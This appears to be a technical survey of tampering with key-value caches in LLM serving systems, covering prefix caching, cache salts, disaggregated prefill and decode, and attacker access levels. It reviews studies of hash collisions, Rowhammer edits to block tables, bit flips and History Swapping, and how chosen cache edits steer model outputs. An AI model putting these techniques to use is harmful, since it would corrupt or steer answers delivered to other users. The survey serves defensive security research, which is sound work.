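# Tampering with key-value caches in shared and disaggregated language model serving

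## How serving systems store, share and move key-value caches

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on calculations over all the text so far. The server keeps the results of earlier calculations in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache, to avoid repeating them. Servers used to compute this cache for one request and discard it when the answer was complete. Many now keep it, reuse it for other requests (sometimes from other customers), copy it to disks and send it between machines.

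This saves a great deal of computation, but it also means that some of the keys and values behind an answer may have been computed earlier, on another machine, for another person. If they are the wrong ones, the model answers from a context that the user never supplied, and the error can't be detected from the user's prompt. Software bugs and memory faults can cause this by accident, and an attacker might cause it on purpose. What an attacker would need depends on where the cache is stored, how the server finds it and who can access it.

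### From prompt to answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, in which a token draws on the tokens before it. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, set out the arithmetic. For the token at position i, the layer multiplies the token's vector by one learned matrix to get a query, q_i, by a second to get a key, k_i, and by a third to get a value, v_i. It then compares the query with the key of every token up to position i, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

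a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_t exp(q_i · k_t / √d),  o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here d is the length of the vectors, and both sums run from position 1 to position i. Keys determine how much each earlier token counts, and values determine what it contributes. Later tokens never need an earlier token's query, so the server stores only keys and values. From the second layer on, a token's vector includes information from the text before it, so its key and value depend on that whole text as well as on the token itself.

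Suppose a user asks which museums in Paris open on Sundays. The server's first phase, prefill, processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer. The second phase, decode, computes the newest token's query, key and value in each layer, adds the key and value to the cache, reads the cache and produces the next token. It repeats this until the model produces an end token. Prefill keeps a graphics processor's (GPU's) arithmetic units busy, while decode spends most of its time waiting for memory. Decode never rereads the prompt's text, so its only record of the user's question is the KV cache.

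### How large the cache is

Qwen3-8B, a small open model that several of the tampering experiments use, makes a convenient example. The configuration file that Qwen, the team behind the model, publishes gives 36 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer (a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side), 128 numbers per head and a number format of 2 bytes. Each token has one key and one value in every head of every layer, so it needs

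2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes = 144 KiB.

Sixteen tokens take 2.25 MiB, and the model's full context of 40,960 tokens takes about 5.6 GiB. A word that takes a few bytes as text takes more than a hundred thousand bytes as cache. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, Yoon and Yu (2026), in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, give 320 KiB per token, or about 21 GB for a context of 64,000 tokens. Most of the engineering described below exists because a cache this large takes a lot of computation to rebuild and too much space to leave in GPU memory.

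### Blocks and the block table

Early serving systems reserved one contiguous stretch of GPU memory for each request, large enough for the longest answer it might produce. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the memory reserved for KV caches in such systems held the states of actual tokens. They developed PagedAttention, a method based on how operating systems manage memory, which divides the cache into fixed-size KV blocks and stores each block wherever there is room. They then used it to build vLLM, an open-source serving engine whose blocks typically hold 16 tokens. vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as earlier systems at the same latency.

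A request's blocks can be scattered across memory, so vLLM tracks them in a block table. Each active request has a row, and entry i of that row, counting from zero, contains the number of the physical block that holds the request's i-th block of tokens. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes the lookup. To find the states for position p, the engine divides p by the block size, then uses the quotient to select the table entry and the remainder to select the slot inside the block. With 16-token blocks, position 37 leads to entry 2 and slot 5. If entry 2 contains 901, attention reads slot 5 of physical block 901.

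Each entry in the block table is a 32-bit integer that doesn't record which request owns the block, so a wrong entry can look valid. The older version of vLLM's model runner keeps the table in the host computer's main memory and copies the active rows to the GPU before each pass through the model. The newer version, which became the default for most models with release 0.25, keeps the table in GPU memory when the model runs on a GPU.

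### Prefix caching

Many prompts begin with the same text, because an operator puts the same instructions in front of every conversation and each new turn of a chat resends the earlier turns. For a given model, a token's key and value depend only on the text up to that token, so two prompts with the same opening have the same keys and values for that opening. Prefix caching therefore keeps KV blocks after a request ends and reuses them for any later request that starts with exactly the same tokens.

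The engine needs a way to recognise a match quickly. It gives each full block a cache key, which it computes with a hash function, a procedure that condenses input of any length into a short number. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the scheme as a chain:

h_j = H(h_(j-1), tokens of block j)

Each key is computed partly from the key before it, so h_j identifies both the block and everything that precedes it. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* lists other inputs to the key, including the identity of any LoRA adapter (a small set of add-on weights that specialises a model) and a hash of any image in the prompt. The default hash function is SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. When a request arrives, the scheduler hashes its prompt block by block and looks up each key. It adds the cached blocks it finds to the request's block table, and prefill computes only the rest.

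Take two prompts, with one word or full stop per token and blocks of four tokens:

| Block | Prompt A | Prompt B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are a helpful | You are a helpful | yes |
| 2 | travel guide . Name | travel guide . Name | yes |
| 3 | three museums in Paris | three parks in Paris | no |
| 4 | open on Sunday mornings | open on Sunday mornings | no |

The prompts share their first two blocks. The third block differs in one word, so its key differs too. The fourth block contains the same words in both prompts, but its key includes the third block's key, so the engine treats the two versions as different. This is correct because "open" follows "museums" in one prompt and "parks" in the other.

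SGLang, another widely used engine, finds matches with a radix tree instead of a hash for each block (*SGLang*, 2023). Each branch holds a run of tokens and leads to the cached states for that run. A new prompt follows the tree from the root for as long as its tokens match. In the example, it would reuse nine tokens, up to and including "three", while the block scheme would reuse eight. SGLang then splits the branch where the prompts diverge. When memory runs short, it deletes the least recently used ends of branches first, so that shared prefixes stay cached longest.

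In vLLM, the block tables of several requests can point to one physical copy of a cache block. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) stress in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* that a full block is immutable only by convention. vLLM does not overwrite it, but no hardware or operating-system mechanism prevents a change. A counter records how many running requests use the block. When the count falls to zero, the block stays available until vLLM needs the space, and a frequently used prompt prefix can remain in memory indefinitely. Prefix caching has been on by default since version 0.6.0.

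Operators have strong reasons to leave prefix caching on. Addagada measured the wait for the first token of an answer on an Nvidia A100 GPU, using a prompt with a 2,119-token opening. The wait was 149.6 milliseconds with nothing cached and 32.8 milliseconds with the opening cached. Coding agents gain even more, because they resend their whole history after every small step. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex by 43 developers and found that 95.7% of the prompt tokens came from a cache. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the share at one company was 99.3% for a cloud model and 86.4% for the company's own vLLM server. Providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens. Ordinary chat probably reuses less. In an hour of sampled traffic from the chatbot Kimi, published in 2024,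 even a cache of unlimited size would have served only 55% of the blocks.

### The cache salt

By default, then, the engine checks only whether the tokens and the model's settings match, not who sent the request. vLLM lets a request carry a cache salt, a string that the engine mixes into the key of the first block. Because each later key depends on the one before it, a different salt changes every key in the chain. Requests with different salts therefore share no blocks, even if their prompts are identical. Requests with the same salt can still share blocks.

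The salt is optional, and in vLLM's request format it defaults to None. Without one, sharing extends across all tenants, meaning all the customers or user groups on the same infrastructure. The documentation recommends a random, secret salt of about 256 bits, which is long enough that an outsider cannot guess it. The salt's stated purpose is to protect privacy, because a quick reply can otherwise reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. By separating cache keys, the salt also determines whose cached states a request may read, so it is relevant to tampering as well.

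### Prefill and decode on different machines

Prefill and decode compete when they run on the same GPU, and one user's long prompt can delay other users' answers. Disaggregated serving runs each phase on its own machines. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calls this the dominant arrangement for large-scale serving. According to *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026), all the major serving frameworks support it, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's Dynamo, and DeepSeek and Gemini use it in production. *ARK* (2026) gives the example of the reference deployment of DeepSeek-V3 on SGLang, which uses 96 GPUs.

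Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mooncake*, trace the path of a request through the system behind Kimi:

1. A central scheduler picks a prefill machine and a decode machine. The prefill machine receives the prompt and a list of reusable blocks, which it loads from main memory elsewhere in the cluster.
2. It computes the missing states and writes the new blocks back to main memory for later requests.
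3. While it is still computing, a separate program sends each layer's keys and values across the network to the decode machine.
4. Once the complete cache has arrived, the decode machine loads it into its GPU and generates the answer.

Two requests in the published Kimi trace show the sharing in step 1. One has 6,955 tokens and the other 6,472, and they share their first 12 blocks. Each Mooncake block holds 512 tokens, so the second request can skip 6,144 tokens, about 95% of its prompt. Qin and colleagues credit the whole design with letting Kimi handle 75% more requests under real workloads.

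The transfers are large even for small models. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* calculates that a 2,000-token context on Llama-3.1-8B produces a cache of about 256 MB. In the coding sessions that Yoon and Yu analysed, the median step added only 1,100 tokens to a context of 66,700, but the cache for the entire context may have to be sent again because the scheduler often chooses the decode machine by how busy it is. Mooncake streams the cache during prefill, whereas vLLM's NIXL connector has the decode machine fetch it afterwards. *Prefill-as-a-Service* places prefill and decode in different data centres and sends the cache between them over ordinary Ethernet.

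### Storage outside the GPU

GPU memory fills within minutes on a busy server, so a user's cache can be evicted before they send their next message. *TokTier* (2026) uses the TraceLab data to show how pauses reduce cache reuse. The cache supplies 96% of the prompt on average when less than a minute has passed since the previous step, but only 17% after more than an hour. Zhu and colleagues calculate that cache misses made the providers process 3.8 times as many tokens as the new text required. Storing caches in something larger and cheaper than GPU memory would avoid much of this extra processing.

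Operators therefore offload KV blocks from the GPU. *Compositional Performance Modeling of LLM Inference Clusters with Hierarchical KV Caching* (2026) distinguishes three tiers: the GPU's own memory, the main memory of the same machine, and storage that is persistent or that several machines can reach. The third tier makes sharing possible. A shared cache tier sits outside any single serving engine, and many workers (the processes that run the model) load cached states from it.

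In *LMCache*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source system of the same name that takes KV caches out of vLLM or SGLang and stores them in main memory, on a local or remote disk, or in Redis, a general-purpose database. It can also carry caches from prefill to decode machines. In their own tests, it raised vLLM's throughput by up to 15 times on tasks such as answering repeated questions about long documents. Mooncake pools the main memory and solid-state disks of a whole cluster, and SGLang has its own shared tier, HiCache. In *DualPath*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why DeepSeek relies on disks. Its coding agents averaged 157 turns, with a context of 32,700 tokens and only 429 new tokens per turn, so 98.7% of tokens were already in the cache. Main memory could hold only a small part of this history. Their system writes each block to disk as soon as it is full, while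 the model is still answering.

Software called a connector links the engine to the shared tier. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. When the engine finds no match in its own memory, the connector computes a second cache key and queries the external store. On a hit, the connector loads the stored states and the engine skips that part of prefill. On a miss, the engine computes the states and the connector writes them to the store, where they may outlast the worker that produced them. The connector's key therefore determines which requests are treated as the same across a fleet of machines. That key need not contain everything in the engine's own key, and Song and colleagues found that it omitted the salt in all three vLLM connectors they audited.

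### Reusing text from the middle of a prompt

Prefix caching reuses cached states only up to the first difference between prompts. If an application reorders the same five documents, or deletes an old remark near the start of a conversation, the system must prefill almost everything after that point again. Position-independent reuse is meant to avoid this work by reusing a passage's cached states even when the text before it has changed.

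The *Cache Key Design* documentation for KVBoost, a small caching project, describes two problems with reusing a passage's cached states elsewhere. The stored keys encode the passage's original position, and the states also depend on the text that preceded it there. A system can correct the position, but it has to recompute at least some of the states to remove the old context.

*Context Language Models* (2026) describes a change to SGLang that moves the surviving key-value states when an application edits a conversation. The moved states stay in memory private to that session and never enter the shared radix tree, which limits how far any resulting error can spread. If no such memory is free, the server runs an ordinary prefill.

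### Five levels of attacker access

An attacker might interfere with a KV cache anywhere it is stored or sent, and attacks differ greatly in how much access they assume. The five levels of access below run roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain. A harder level does not always include the easier ones. For example, someone who can write to a storage server may have no account with the language model service.

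1. Ordinary requests only. The attacker is a customer who chooses prompts and optional request fields, reads the answers and times them. Such a person cannot write to the cache directly, but the server computes and stores states for whatever text it receives. Addagada assumes an attacker of this kind.
2. Code running on the same physical machine. The attacker rents part of the hardware that serves the model and has no permission to touch the engine's memory. Yamamoto and Matsuura start from this position, and so do Wang and colleagues. Both consider Rowhammer, a technique in which rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in the neighbouring rows.
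3. A place on the network between workers. The attacker can observe the traffic that carries KV caches from prefill to decode machines, and can alter or replace it if the transfer software does not authenticate what it receives.
4. Write access to the shared store. The attacker holds credentials for the database, disk or memory pool behind a shared cache tier, or finds it open. Replacing the states under an existing cache key would affect every worker that later loads them, unless the worker checks them first.
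5. Control of a serving worker. The attacker runs code inside the process that holds the model and can change cached states, block tables and anything else there. Someone with this much power could simply rewrite the answers. Tampering with the cache adds something mainly when the worker also writes to a shared tier, because altered states can then reach machines that the attacker does not control.

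## Why a changed cache changes the output, and when reuse is exact

Someone who can write to a KV cache can change a stored value, a stored key or both. The attention formula uses values and keys very differently, as a small example shows.

### Editing a value and editing a key

For one attention head and a new token with query q, the attention formula given earlier gives cached token j the score s_j = q · k_j / √d. The softmax function divides each exponential exp(s_j) by the sum of all the exponentials to get the weights a_j, and the output is o = Σ_j a_j v_j.

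Adding Δ to the value v_j adds exactly a_j Δ to the output o. This effect is linear because the attention weights don't change. Adding a vector δ to the key k_j instead changes that token's score by q · δ / √d. The softmax exponentiates the new score and rescales all the weights, so every token's weight changes, including those of tokens whose keys were not edited.

Suppose the cache holds three tokens, and each value is a single number:

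| Cache | Scores | Weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2, 1, 0 | .665, .245, .090 | 1, 0, 0 | .665 |
| Third value edited | 2, 1, 0 | .665, .245, .090 | 1, 0, 5 | 1.115 |
| Third key edited | 2, 1, 4 | .114, .042, .844 | 1, 0, 0 | .114 |
| Both edited | 2, 1, 4 | .114, .042, .844 | 1, 0, 5 | 4.333 |

The third token has only 9% of the attention, so raising its value by 5 adds .45 to the output. The key edit takes most of the attention away from the first token, which then contributes almost nothing to the output even though its own key and value are intact. A key edit alone can't move the output outside the range of the stored values, here 0 to 1, because the output is still a weighted average of them. A value edit has no such limit, but its effect is scaled by the token's attention weight. Someone who edits both can control a token's value and how much it counts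 in the output.

Both effects also depend on the later query. An edited value has almost no effect if later tokens don't attend to that position, and the same key edit can raise the score for one query and lower it for another. Yamamoto and Matsuura flip bits only in values because a changed value reaches the attention output directly, whereas the softmax redistributes the effect of a changed key.

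The linear relationship holds for a single attention step, but the layers above it are not linear. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) explain how an edit spreads in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. An edit in one layer does not change the earlier tokens' stored states in higher layers, because the model has already processed those tokens. New tokens, however, read the edited state and carry its effect into higher layers. They then write altered keys and values into the cache, and later tokens read those too.

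### A ceiling on the deviation

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, derive a limit on how much damage edited keys can do. Their attack, Malicious Token Injection, adds a vector δ_j to a stored key. If the edits have size at most ε, they obtain

‖Δz‖₂ ≤ ε ‖q‖₂  and  ‖Δa‖₁ ≤ L ε ‖q‖₂

Here Δz is the change in the scores, ‖Δa‖₁ is the total change in the attention weights, and L is a constant that limits how much the softmax output changes for a given change in the scores. The bound follows because a score is an inner product of a query and a key, which is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The factor √d is absorbed into ε.

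The analysis assumes that only keys change, that the edits have a fixed maximum size, that the attacker does not adapt them to the model's behaviour, and that the scores stay within a bounded range. It is inconsistent about the limit ε, which the main text applies to all the edits taken together and the appendix applies to each key separately. If every one of 10,000 cached keys changes by ε, the combined change in the scores can be 100 times (√10,000) as large as the main text's version allows. The theorem also refers to the next-token logits, the numbers from which the model picks its next token, although the derivation starts from attention scores. The computation between the two involves the stored values and all the later layers, but the bound does not include the size of the values.

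The bound also stops being informative for large edits. The key edit in the table raised one score by 4. The softmax satisfies the inequality with L = 1, so the bound allows a total change of 4 in the weights. Any two sets of weights that each add up to 1 differ by at most 2 in total, so the bound rules out nothing here. The actual change was about 1.5.

More importantly, an upper bound on deviation limits how far the scores can move, but doesn't show that any edit moves them that far. An attacker who wants the model to recommend a particular drug needs an edit that, after all the remaining layers, gives that drug's name a higher score than every other candidate. A bound of this kind can't establish whether such an edit exists. Hossain and colleagues measured deviations well below their bound. Their experiments mostly add noise to keys, erase them or rotate them, and are better evidence that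 attackers can damage the output than that they can choose it.

### Steering a frozen model with written states

Better evidence of control comes from research unrelated to tampering. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adapts a language model to a task without changing its weights. It places a short run of extra keys and values before the prompt in every layer. These are free parameters, not computed from any text, and training adjusts them to make the model more likely to produce the desired outputs.

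One task was to turn a list of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. With the trained prefix, GPT-2 Medium scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written answers, compared with 68.2 after retraining the whole model. The prefix had about 250,000 trainable numbers, and the model had 345 million. A trained prefix did slightly worse than full retraining at summarising news articles, so written states do not always work as well as new weights.

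To test how much of this power depends on writing to every layer, Li and Liang then trained only the vectors that enter the first layer and let the model compute the rest. The best score fell to 62.2. An ordinary prompt is even more restricted, because its input vectors must be those of real words. On this evidence, write access to the cache gives more control than write access to the prompt. A single trained position between the facts and the answer scored 67.9, so this control does not require many positions or a place at the very beginning.

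Later work steers newer models in similar ways. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) cached examples of careful and careless code, took the difference between their values, and added a multiple of it to the values Qwen3-8B had cached for a coding task. No text would produce the resulting states. The model's score for defensive programming rose from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale of 0 to 9, but examples in the prompt worked better, at 3.67. A somewhat stronger edit left only 20% of the outputs syntactically valid. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted states computed from written guidance into a few selected layers (5 of 48 in their example), whereas a prompt leaves states in every layer. Their model averaged 76.9% on university-level physics problems, compared with 75.4% when the guidance was in the prompt.

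Keys are harder to edit than values. When Pustovit did the same arithmetic on keys as well as values, only 27% of outputs remained coherent. Models such as Qwen3 rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and adding keys with different rotations gives a meaningless result. But Belitsky and colleagues added vectors to both keys and values at a single token position, matched to where they had extracted the vectors. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions, though it fell slightly on school mathematics. The problem may therefore be mismatched positions rather than editing keys in itself.

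Written states have limited influence on a model's output. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes attention with a prefix as the original attention output, scaled down, plus the prefix's values, weighted by the attention they receive. It also points out that a prefix gets a smaller share when the user's input is long, so a few altered positions may matter less in a long conversation. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that trained prefixes can steer even untrained networks, but not to every goal. For instance, no prefix could make a network trained on coins of every possible bias predict optimally for a mixture of two particular coins.

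Researchers in all these studies could also run the model freely and refine or select their edits. An attacker with write access to the cache and a copy of an open model could do much the same. An attacker who can only flip an arbitrary bit would need luck to cause more than a random change.

### Why exact prefix reuse should be harmless

An attacker who can only send requests has to rely on the states that the server computes from the attacker's text. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that with exact prefix reuse, the attacker gains no influence when another user's request later reuses those states.

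Their argument rests on two properties of the model. It is deterministic, so the same inputs give the same states, and it is causal, so a token's states depend only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose two prompts have identical tokens in positions 1 to S. In the first layer, those positions start with the same vectors, so their keys and values are the same. Attention at each position reads only that position and earlier ones, all of which match, so the vectors that enter the second layer match as well. The same reasoning applies to each layer in turn. The cached states for the first S tokens are therefore exactly those the model would have computed from the second prompt anyway:

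K̃_1:S = K_1:S,  Ṽ_1:S = V_1:S

Text the first sender wrote after position S does not affect the cached keys and values up to S. Reusing them only shortens the second sender's wait.

Pustovit tested this equality by supplying the same background paragraphs either in the prompt or as a precomputed cache. The two methods produced identical outputs on all 500 questions with Qwen3-8B and all 200 with Llama-3.1-8B. On a busy server the match may be slightly imperfect, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can affect rounding. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) notes that changing which requests run together can change an answer. An altered output therefore does not prove tampering or harm.

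Zhang and colleagues conclude from the equality that the prefix cache is "secure" in the sense that an attacker can't manipulate the output without system-level privileges to modify the cache directly.

### Five assumptions behind the argument

The argument is sound as transformer mathematics, but it assumes that the server stores and retrieves states correctly. This requires that cache keys never collide, that the whole preceding text and the model configuration match, that the stored bytes are intact, and that the block table points to the right block. Published evidence contradicts each of these assumptions, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

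**Cache keys never collide.** The proof assumes that the server compares tokens, but vLLM compares hashes. Hashes have a fixed length and prompts do not, so some different prompts must share a hash, and safety depends on nobody being able to find them. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such prompts for vLLM when it still used Python's built-in hash function, and the server reused the wrong states. The attack needed only ordinary requests, which makes it the most direct counterexample to the claim about privileges. vLLM has since fixed the flaw. SGLang's tree compares the tokens themselves, and Wu and colleagues list it as unaffected by collisions between text prefixes.

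**The whole preceding text matches.** Position-independent reuse deliberately drops this condition. Pustovit shows that this can lower accuracy even without an attacker. Two caches built separately and then joined gave 78.0% accuracy on a set of questions, compared with 84.5% when the model computed the second cache with the first in front of it. Zhang and colleagues found that putting different text before a passage changed its keys by about 50% and its values by about 25%, while random noise of 20% was enough to alter the model's output. They could also control the answer, by optimising the preceding text until the stored states led to one they had picked. This finding doesn't refute their "secure" verdict, which covers only prefix caching.

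**The model configuration matches.** A LoRA adapter or an update to the model's weights changes the matrices that produce keys and values, so two workers can compute different states from identical text. Song and colleagues found that shared cache tiers could return states computed under one adapter to a request that had selected another. Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64 with no attacker involved. The requests meet the *HIJACKKV* paper's definition of a prefix hit because their tokens match from the start, but they still receive the wrong states.

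**The stored bytes are intact.** The proof covers what the engine wrote, but a later request may read something different. Yamamoto and Matsuura used software to flip single bits in shared blocks and found that flips at 13 of the 16 bit positions in a stored number produced coherent but altered answers. This is weaker evidence of an attack, because they assumed that an attacker could flip any chosen bit and did not show it on real memory.

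**The block table points to the right block.** Wang and colleagues used physical Rowhammer to change an entry in the block table, so that one request read a block belonging to another tenant. A checksum over the block's contents would not have caught this, because the attack left the cached states exactly as the engine had written them for the other tenant. vLLM's maintainers confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026.

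## Experiments that overwrite cached states directly

Several research groups have written altered states into a model's cache and recorded what the model produced next. They ran the models themselves, so they already had the write access that an attacker would first have to obtain. Their results show what an attacker could do with that access, in particular whether they could choose the output or only spoil it.

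### History Swapping

In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) replaced part of a model's cache partway through an answer with states from an answer on another topic, a method they call History Swapping. They ran four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on a request to explain the life cycle of a star and saved each model's cache. They also asked each model for a technical explanation of espresso extraction. Partway through the espresso answer, they overwrote the most recent stretch of the cache with an equally long stretch from the start of the saved star cache, and let the model continue.

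The experiment varied when the swap happened (at 20%, 40% or 60% of the target length), how much of the cache was replaced (25%, 50% or 75%), the target length (1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens) and which layers were changed. This gave 324 configurations. The answer changed topic in 64 of them, or about 20%, and in all 64 the swap covered every layer.

The 20% figure understates how well History Swapping works when it overwrites every layer. Four models, three swap points, three swap sizes and three lengths make 108 combinations, so the 324 runs must consist of 108 that overwrote every layer, 108 that overwrote only the first quarter of the layers and 108 that overwrote only the last quarter. The attack therefore changed the topic in 64 of the 108 full-layer runs, or 59%, and in none of the other 216.

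Model size made little difference. Each model had 27 full-layer runs, and between 14 and 18 of them changed topic. Length mattered more. Of the 36 runs at each length, 15 changed topic at 1,024 tokens, 28 at 2,048 and 21 at 4,096. The experiment's design may explain part of this pattern. Short runs leave little time for a slow change to appear. In the longest runs, most answers ended at around 2,000 tokens despite the higher limit, and three-quarters had ended by token 2,139. A swap at 60% of 4,096 tokens would come at about token 2,458, so some of the apparent failures are probably runs that finished before the swap.

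The 64 successful runs took different courses. Some models switched to stars immediately and stayed there. Others switched and then drifted back, alternating between stars and coffee. Others kept writing about coffee for hundreds of tokens before changing abruptly. There were also runs in which the text collapsed into repetition without changing topic, though Ganesh and colleagues don't give a count for each outcome. Three runs of Qwen3-8B, which differed only in the size of the swap, show how hard the result is to predict:

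| Share of cache replaced | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|
| 25% | About 800 more tokens on coffee, then stars, with both in the conclusion |
| 50% | Repeated patterns such as "1000" until the token limit |
| 75% | Stars immediately, then a summary table about coffee near the end |

The coffee table appeared consistently, even after the largest swaps. Ganesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model plans the structure of its answer early and that the plan survives the attack. But the swap replaced only the most recent positions, so the model may simply have attended again to the user's question, which was still in the cache.

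The swapped states also carried the wrong positions, because the published algorithm copies the star states into their new places without correcting the position-dependent rotation of their keys. In the 25% run above, this made the star text's apparent distance from later tokens about 600 positions too large. In the 75% run, the error was about 200 positions. The larger swap therefore also reduced the foreign text's apparent distance, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The position errors may also have contributed to the collapses, since such errors hurt accuracy when Pustovit joined separately built caches. An attacker who corrected the rotation might get more reliable results, but Ganesh and colleagues didn't test this.

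No swap limited to the later layers changed the topic, contrary to the claim in their introduction that overwriting later layers can consistently redirect the output. Such swaps did have smaller effects. In one run, Qwen3-14B had reached item 8 of a numbered list and went back to item 6 after the swap. The same swap in the first quarter of the layers left the list in order.

All 324 runs used the same two topics, espresso and stars, which are different enough to make a change obvious. The experiment shows that a foreign stretch of cache can take over an answer. It does not show whether one could insert a single false claim into an answer that stays on its subject, which would probably matter more to an attacker.

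### Malicious Token Injection

Hossain and colleagues, who derived the bound on key edits discussed earlier, also tested such edits on real models. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Malicious Token Injection adds random noise to cached keys, sets them to zero, or rotates them, which changes their direction but not their length. None of these edits inserts specific content into the cache.

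Zeroing a key does not remove its token, though they describe it as removing the key from the cache. A key of zero gives a score of zero, which still receives some weight from the softmax. In the three-token example from the previous section, zeroing the first key would reduce the first token's weight from 66.5% to 21.2%, and its value would still contribute to the output.

The effects on next-token prediction varied widely. Rotation made GPT-2 Medium's first choice of token correct 16.7% less often and more than doubled its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Zeroing keys in LLaMA-2 7B left accuracy unchanged and lowered perplexity by 43%, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. Noise changed GPT-2 Small's predictions no more than a new random seed can. Each test used a different model, edit and text collection, so the results don't show which edit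 does the most damage.

The largest losses were on two standard language tasks. Accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell from 91.0% to 69.5%. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, the score fell from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100. However, both results used a noise setting of 5.0, which is 25 times the top of the paper's stated range of 0.01 to 0.2. They show that very heavy noise destroys the model's ability to locate text, but they are weak evidence about edits small enough to escape notice.

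Milder tests had smaller effects. In a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, adding noise to the cached documents lowered the average score for how well the documents supported the answers from 0.325 to 0.287. Editing states only while the model was writing had almost no effect. An agent built on Phi-3 Mini completed 33.3% of its tasks with and without the noise. A second agent completed none even without an attack, so an attack could not lower its completion rate.

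In all of these tests, an attack succeeds if it worsens the model's score. The paper also describes a procedure that searches for the most harmful edit to a key, but its results tables cover only noise, zeroing and rotation, so they include no tests of steering.

### Chosen edits against random ones

To show steering, an experiment has to compare a chosen edit with a random one of the same strength. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, using a system of four Qwen3-4B agents that solve problems together and pass each other KV caches instead of written messages.

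The researchers first attacked the system with ordinary malicious text and kept the problems that it solved correctly without the attack and wrongly with it. They computed how the attack had changed the cached states and extracted a common direction from those changes. They then ran the system with no malicious text and added that direction to a cache as one agent passed it to the next. Without any edit, the system solved 87.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. Averaged over the three handoffs between agents, the edits gave these accuracies:

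| Part of the cache edited | Chosen direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 65.5% | 89.6% |
| Values | 87.8% | 92.4% |
| Keys and values | 47.2% | 83.5% |

The chosen direction did far more damage than a random one, especially when the edit changed both keys and values. Some of the gap comes from selection, because the table uses the most damaging settings that still produced valid output. Across all valid settings that edited both keys and values, the median accuracy was 81.0%. On new problems, the selected edits kept 92% of their effect, so the effect isn't only luck.

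The errors could also be specific. One problem asked how many grams of a food a person could eat within a calorie limit, and the correct answer was 48. After the edit, the system answered 0 because it assumed that the person had to eat whole servings, the same mistake the text attack had caused. The attackers' goal was any wrong answer, so they steered the system toward an error without fully controlling its output.

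*KVMARK* (2026), a proposal for watermarking caches, overgeneralizes when it cites these results as establishing that values are the least disruptive part of the cache to modify. The ranking applies to one way of extracting directions, and Pustovit changed a model's coding style by editing values alone.

### What benign cache editing achieves

Researchers who edit caches to improve a model have more reason to measure how well they control its output, because they want a particular result. Belitsky and colleagues wanted small models to reason step by step without being told to. They wrote pairs of prompts with worked examples, one showing the reasoning and the other only the answers. They averaged the differences between the paired prompts' cached states at the last token, then added this average to the cache of a new prompt.

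They made this edit once, after prefill and before the model began its answer. Other steering methods usually have to change the model's internal vectors again for every new token. Every later token can attend to the edited state, so a single write by an attacker could influence a whole answer.

The edit clearly changed how the models answered. Across four sets of questions, Llama-3.2-3B's average answer grew from 160 to 285 tokens, compared with 181 when the prompt told it to think step by step. Accuracy changed less consistently. Llama-3.1-70B improved from 66.2% to 73.6% on a set of mathematics problems, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76.3% to 75.8% on school arithmetic.

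Belitsky and colleagues also tried to control the style of reasoning. They extracted edits for five styles and applied each to 20 science questions on a very small model, SmolLM2-360M. The answers matched the intended style 95% of the time for numbered steps and for chains of cause and effect, 90% for analogies, 35% for a strategy followed by its execution, and 15% for annotated deductions. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but they show that writing to the cache can select one style of answer over another, and that some styles are much easier to induce than others.

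Pustovit used a single cache to give Qwen3-8B background facts and, through an edit to its values, to push the model towards formal writing. At moderate strength, the model answered 73.0% of questions correctly, compared with 72.5% without the edit, while its answers became more formal and grew from 35 words to 45. At the highest strength, accuracy fell to 40.5%. A moderate edit of this kind would be hard to notice because the answers are as accurate as before.

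### Forcing a particular decision

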